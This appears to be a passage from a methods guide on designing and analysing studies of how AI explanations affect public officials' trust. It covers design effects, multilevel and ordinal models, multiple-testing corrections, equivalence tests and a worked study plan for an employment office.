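Asking each official for more ratings adds less information than the number of ratings suggests, because ratings from one person tend to be alike. A counsellor who finds the software impressive may give every prediction a 6, while her colleague gives every prediction a 4. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between people. It is 0 when one person's ratings are no more alike than ratings from different people, and 1 when each person always repeats her own rating, so that a second rating from her adds nothing.

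The design effect is the factor by which this similarity reduces the information in the ratings. If each person rates m cases, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Suppose 120 officials rate eight cases each. Half of the officials always see explanations and half never do. If the intraclass correlation is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.4 = 3.8. The 960 ratings then provide as much information about the effect of explanations as about 253 independent ratings (960 ÷ 3.8).

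Researchers who treated all 960 ratings as independent would think their estimate almost twice as precise as it is. They would get a significant result about 31% of the time, instead of 5%, even if explanations had no effect.

Adding officials would help much more than giving each one more cases, which would make little difference. If the 120 officials rated 20 cases each, their 2,400 ratings would be equivalent to 279 independent ones, and no number of cases could raise that above 300 (120 ÷ 0.4). If 240 officials rated four cases each, the total would still be 960 ratings, but they would be equivalent to 436 independent ones.

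This problem may affect one of Mehrotra and colleagues' findings. Their 180 online participants rated the usefulness of what they saw in each of eight rounds, and the ratings differed significantly between types of explanation. The reported test has 1,436 degrees of freedom, which matches a test that treats all 1,440 ratings, in four groups, as independent. By the design-effect formula, an intraclass correlation of about 0.09 would be enough to make the result non-significant.

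### Changing the explanation within a person or by office

Researchers can avoid most of this loss by showing each official some cases with explanations and some without. If all 120 officials rate four of each, a generous rater raises both averages equally, so her generosity cancels out of the comparison. The 960 ratings then give as precise a comparison as 960 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 1,600, independent ones. The gain is smaller if explanations affect some officials more than others.

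When each person sees every version of an explanation, one version can affect how they treat the next. With only three fraud analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues randomly assigned purchases, rather than people, to conditions, so every analyst saw every condition. Analysts were somewhat slower with SHAP, the first explanation they saw, than with random explanations near the end. The researchers suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then. Varying the order would have helped to separate its effect from that of the explanation type. The 500 purchases per condition provide good evidence about these three analysts, but little about how others would behave.

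Agencies may prefer to give explanations to whole offices because this is easier to organise and keeps colleagues from comparing screens, but it greatly reduces the information a study provides. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* reports a European employment experiment whose main analysis covered 5,728 decisions from six job centres, or about 955 per centre. If only 2% of the variation in accuracy came from differences between centres, the design effect would be about 20, and the decisions would provide about as much information as 285 independent ones. The researchers adjusted for the risk score and the time period, but do not mention adjusting for the job centre. One of the three control centres also handled 62% of the control group's registrations, so anything unusual about that centre would strongly affect the group's results.

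With six centres, there are only 20 ways to choose the three that receive explanations. Even if explanations had no effect, all three centres with them would make more accurate decisions than all three without, or all three would make less accurate ones, in 2 of the 20 possible assignments, or 10%. A two-sided test based only on the centres' ranks could therefore never reach the 5% threshold, however many jobseekers each centre saw. Researchers need more centres, or they need to assign counsellors at random within each centre.

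### Models for repeated ratings

A multilevel model allows for the fact that some people and some cases get higher ratings than others:

rating = average + b × explained + official's tendency + case's tendency + remainder

"Explained" is 1 if the official saw an explanation and 0 if not, so b is the effect of explanations. The official's tendency is how far her trust ratings are above or below average across all cases, and the case's tendency is how far its ratings are above or below average across all officials. The model estimates how much these tendencies vary, so researchers do not have to guess the intraclass correlation. They can also let b differ between officials, or add a tendency for each office, though six offices are too few to estimate the variation between offices well.

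Selten and colleagues used a related method, generalised estimating equations, which estimates the average effect and corrects its margin of error without modelling each person. They reached the same conclusions with tests that treated the ratings as independent. This is unsurprising, since each officer gave only about 2.4 ratings on average and got a newly drawn condition for each scenario. The choice of method would matter much more if each official gave 20 ratings under a single condition.

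### Are ratings numbers or ordered categories?

Averaging ratings assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Suppose 30 officials rate an attribution and all answer 5, while another 30 rate a counterfactual and 20 answer 4 and 10 answer 7. Both averages are 5.0, but if we pick one official at random from each group, the attribution gets the higher rating two times out of three. The averages are equal only because we assumed that the distance from 5 to 7 is twice the distance from 4 to 5. If we scored the top answer as 6 instead of 7, the counterfactual's average would fall to 4.67.

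An ordinal model uses only the order of the answers:

log-odds of answering above k = b × explained + official's tendency − threshold for k

Here k is a point on the scale, and the model estimates a separate threshold for each one, so the steps between points can differ in size. The effect b shifts the odds of giving a higher answer.

The choice of statistical model can change a conclusion about calibration. Suppose officials rate 80% of right predictions and 50% of wrong ones at 6 or 7, and explanations double the odds of such a rating in both cases. The shares rise to 89% and 67%. The increase is almost twice as large for wrong predictions, so explanations appear to have made calibration worse. In the ordinal model, the shift is the same for both, and the share for right predictions rose less because it started closer to 100%. Researchers cannot tell from ratings alone whether the officials'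 trust had reached its limit or the scale was too short to record more.

One argument for averages is that a manager will understand "0.4 points higher" more easily than a ratio of odds. The mean of several items also takes many more values than a single answer, which makes it more like an ordinary measurement. Ordinal models also rest on assumptions, usually that b is the same at every threshold. This assumption fails in the example with 30 officials, where everyone who saw the attribution answered 5, while a third of those who saw the counterfactual answered above 5 and the rest answered 4 or below. Officials who saw the attribution were therefore more likely to answer above 4 but less likely to answer above 5. No single shift can describe that, so researchers should also show how many people gave each answer.

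Wuttke and colleagues used both approaches in their study of British citizens. They analysed trust and perceived control with multilevel models, and used an ordinal model for a question with three possible answers (more AI, less AI or "just right"). This division also makes sense for studies of officials. Researchers can treat the mean of several items as a number, use an ordinal model for single questions, and report whether the other method would change the conclusion.

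### Several tests, and effects too small to matter

If researchers test the effect of an explanation on ten unrelated outcomes, they have about a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if the explanation does nothing (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.005 for ten tests. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. If three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, all three are significant under Holm's method but only the first is under Bonferroni. Naming one main outcome in advance reduces the need for either correction.

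The opposite mistake is to read a non-significant result as proof of no effect. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics to online participants with useful explanations ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"), empty ones ("This move is the most advantageous") or none. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, and the researchers conclude that people are equally satisfied with any coherent explanation. But each group had only about 30 people, so if the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, the study could easily have missed a real difference of half a point.

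To show that an effect is negligible, researchers must first decide on the smallest effect that would matter. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval and conclude that the effect is negligible if the whole interval is closer to zero than this threshold. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error.

In the police study, the 90% interval for the effect of explanations runs from about −0.09 to 0.36 points. The effect is negligible if the smallest effect that matters is 0.4 points, but it may not be if the smallest that matters is 0.3. Selten and colleagues write that they found "no effect of explanations on trust" but acknowledge that a larger sample might reveal a small one.

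Since the margin can decide the result, researchers should set it before they see the data and base it on something the agency cares about. In the police study, officers whose trust was 0.3 points higher were less than 2 percentage points more likely to follow the advice. A police chief might reasonably think that difference too small to justify the cost of building explanations.

### A study plan for the employment office

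Suppose the counsellor's employment service has eight offices and wants to know whether feature attributions help counsellors trust right predictions more than wrong ones. It invites all 160 of its counsellors, and 120 agree to take part.

| What the researchers do | Reason |
|---|---|
| An outside team runs the study during working hours and keeps individual answers from managers | Busy counsellors can take part, and they have less reason to fear an honest answer |
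| Within each office, assign counsellors at random to no explanation, a real attribution or an empty explanation (40 in each group overall) | Differences between offices cancel out, and the empty explanation shows whether any text would have the same effect |
| Use past cases with recorded outcomes, from a time when no coaching was available | The researchers know which predictions were right, and no coaching could have changed the outcomes |
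| Start with eight practice cases and reveal their outcomes | Counsellors see the model succeed and fail before they rate it |
| Give each counsellor 24 further cases, 18 with right predictions and 6 with wrong ones | This matches the model's real accuracy of 75%, so counsellors are no more suspicious than they should be at work |
| Draw these cases at random from a pool of 120, the same pool for every group | The result does not depend on a few odd cases, and no group gets easier ones |
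| After each prediction, ask for a decision and then for answers to three trust items about that prediction | Researchers can compare both reliance and trust for right and wrong predictions |
| At the end, show an attribution and a counterfactual, ask which the counsellor would trust more, and whether she would trust it enough to use | An earlier comparison would reveal the purpose of the study, and the second question shows whether she trusts either |

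The chess study shows why the empty explanation is worth including. Participants who saw empty explanations had the highest average score during practice, but their average fell by 21% when they played without help. The average for those who had seen useful explanations rose slightly. Without a separate test, the empty explanations could have seemed the most helpful.

The main outcome is the gap between a counsellor's average trust in right predictions and her average trust in wrong ones. The researchers compare this gap between the group shown real attributions and the group shown no explanation. Subtracting one average from the other removes each counsellor's general tendency to rate high or low. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and an intraclass correlation of 0.4, and counsellors' true gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5, the study would have 80% power to detect a change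 of about 0.4 points in the gap. In the earlier example with 100 predictions, explanations reduced the gap by 0.8 points. The study measures the overall level of trust less precisely and could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.5 points.

The researchers publish their analysis plan before anyone takes part. It specifies the main outcome, the multilevel model, the smallest change that would matter and Holm's method for all other tests. It also specifies whose answers they will exclude, because exclusions made afterwards can unbalance the groups. Shymanski and colleagues removed test attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This cut the attempts from 371 to 208 and left 25 of 31 people in the group with empty explanations, but only 25 of 37 in the group with useful ones.

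Researchers can have good reasons to change a published plan. Selten and colleagues replaced their registered regressions with a method suited to repeated ratings, and dropped a group of officers who had received no AI recommendation. They listed these changes, so readers can judge them.

The employment service should also decide in advance what it will do with each result. If real attributions widen the gap and empty ones don't, it has a good reason to install the real ones. If both raise trust equally and neither widens the gap, it should not show attributions, even if most counsellors choose the attribution at the end. If the interval is too wide to tell whether the gap widened, the service could repeat the study with counsellors from another region before it pays for the software.
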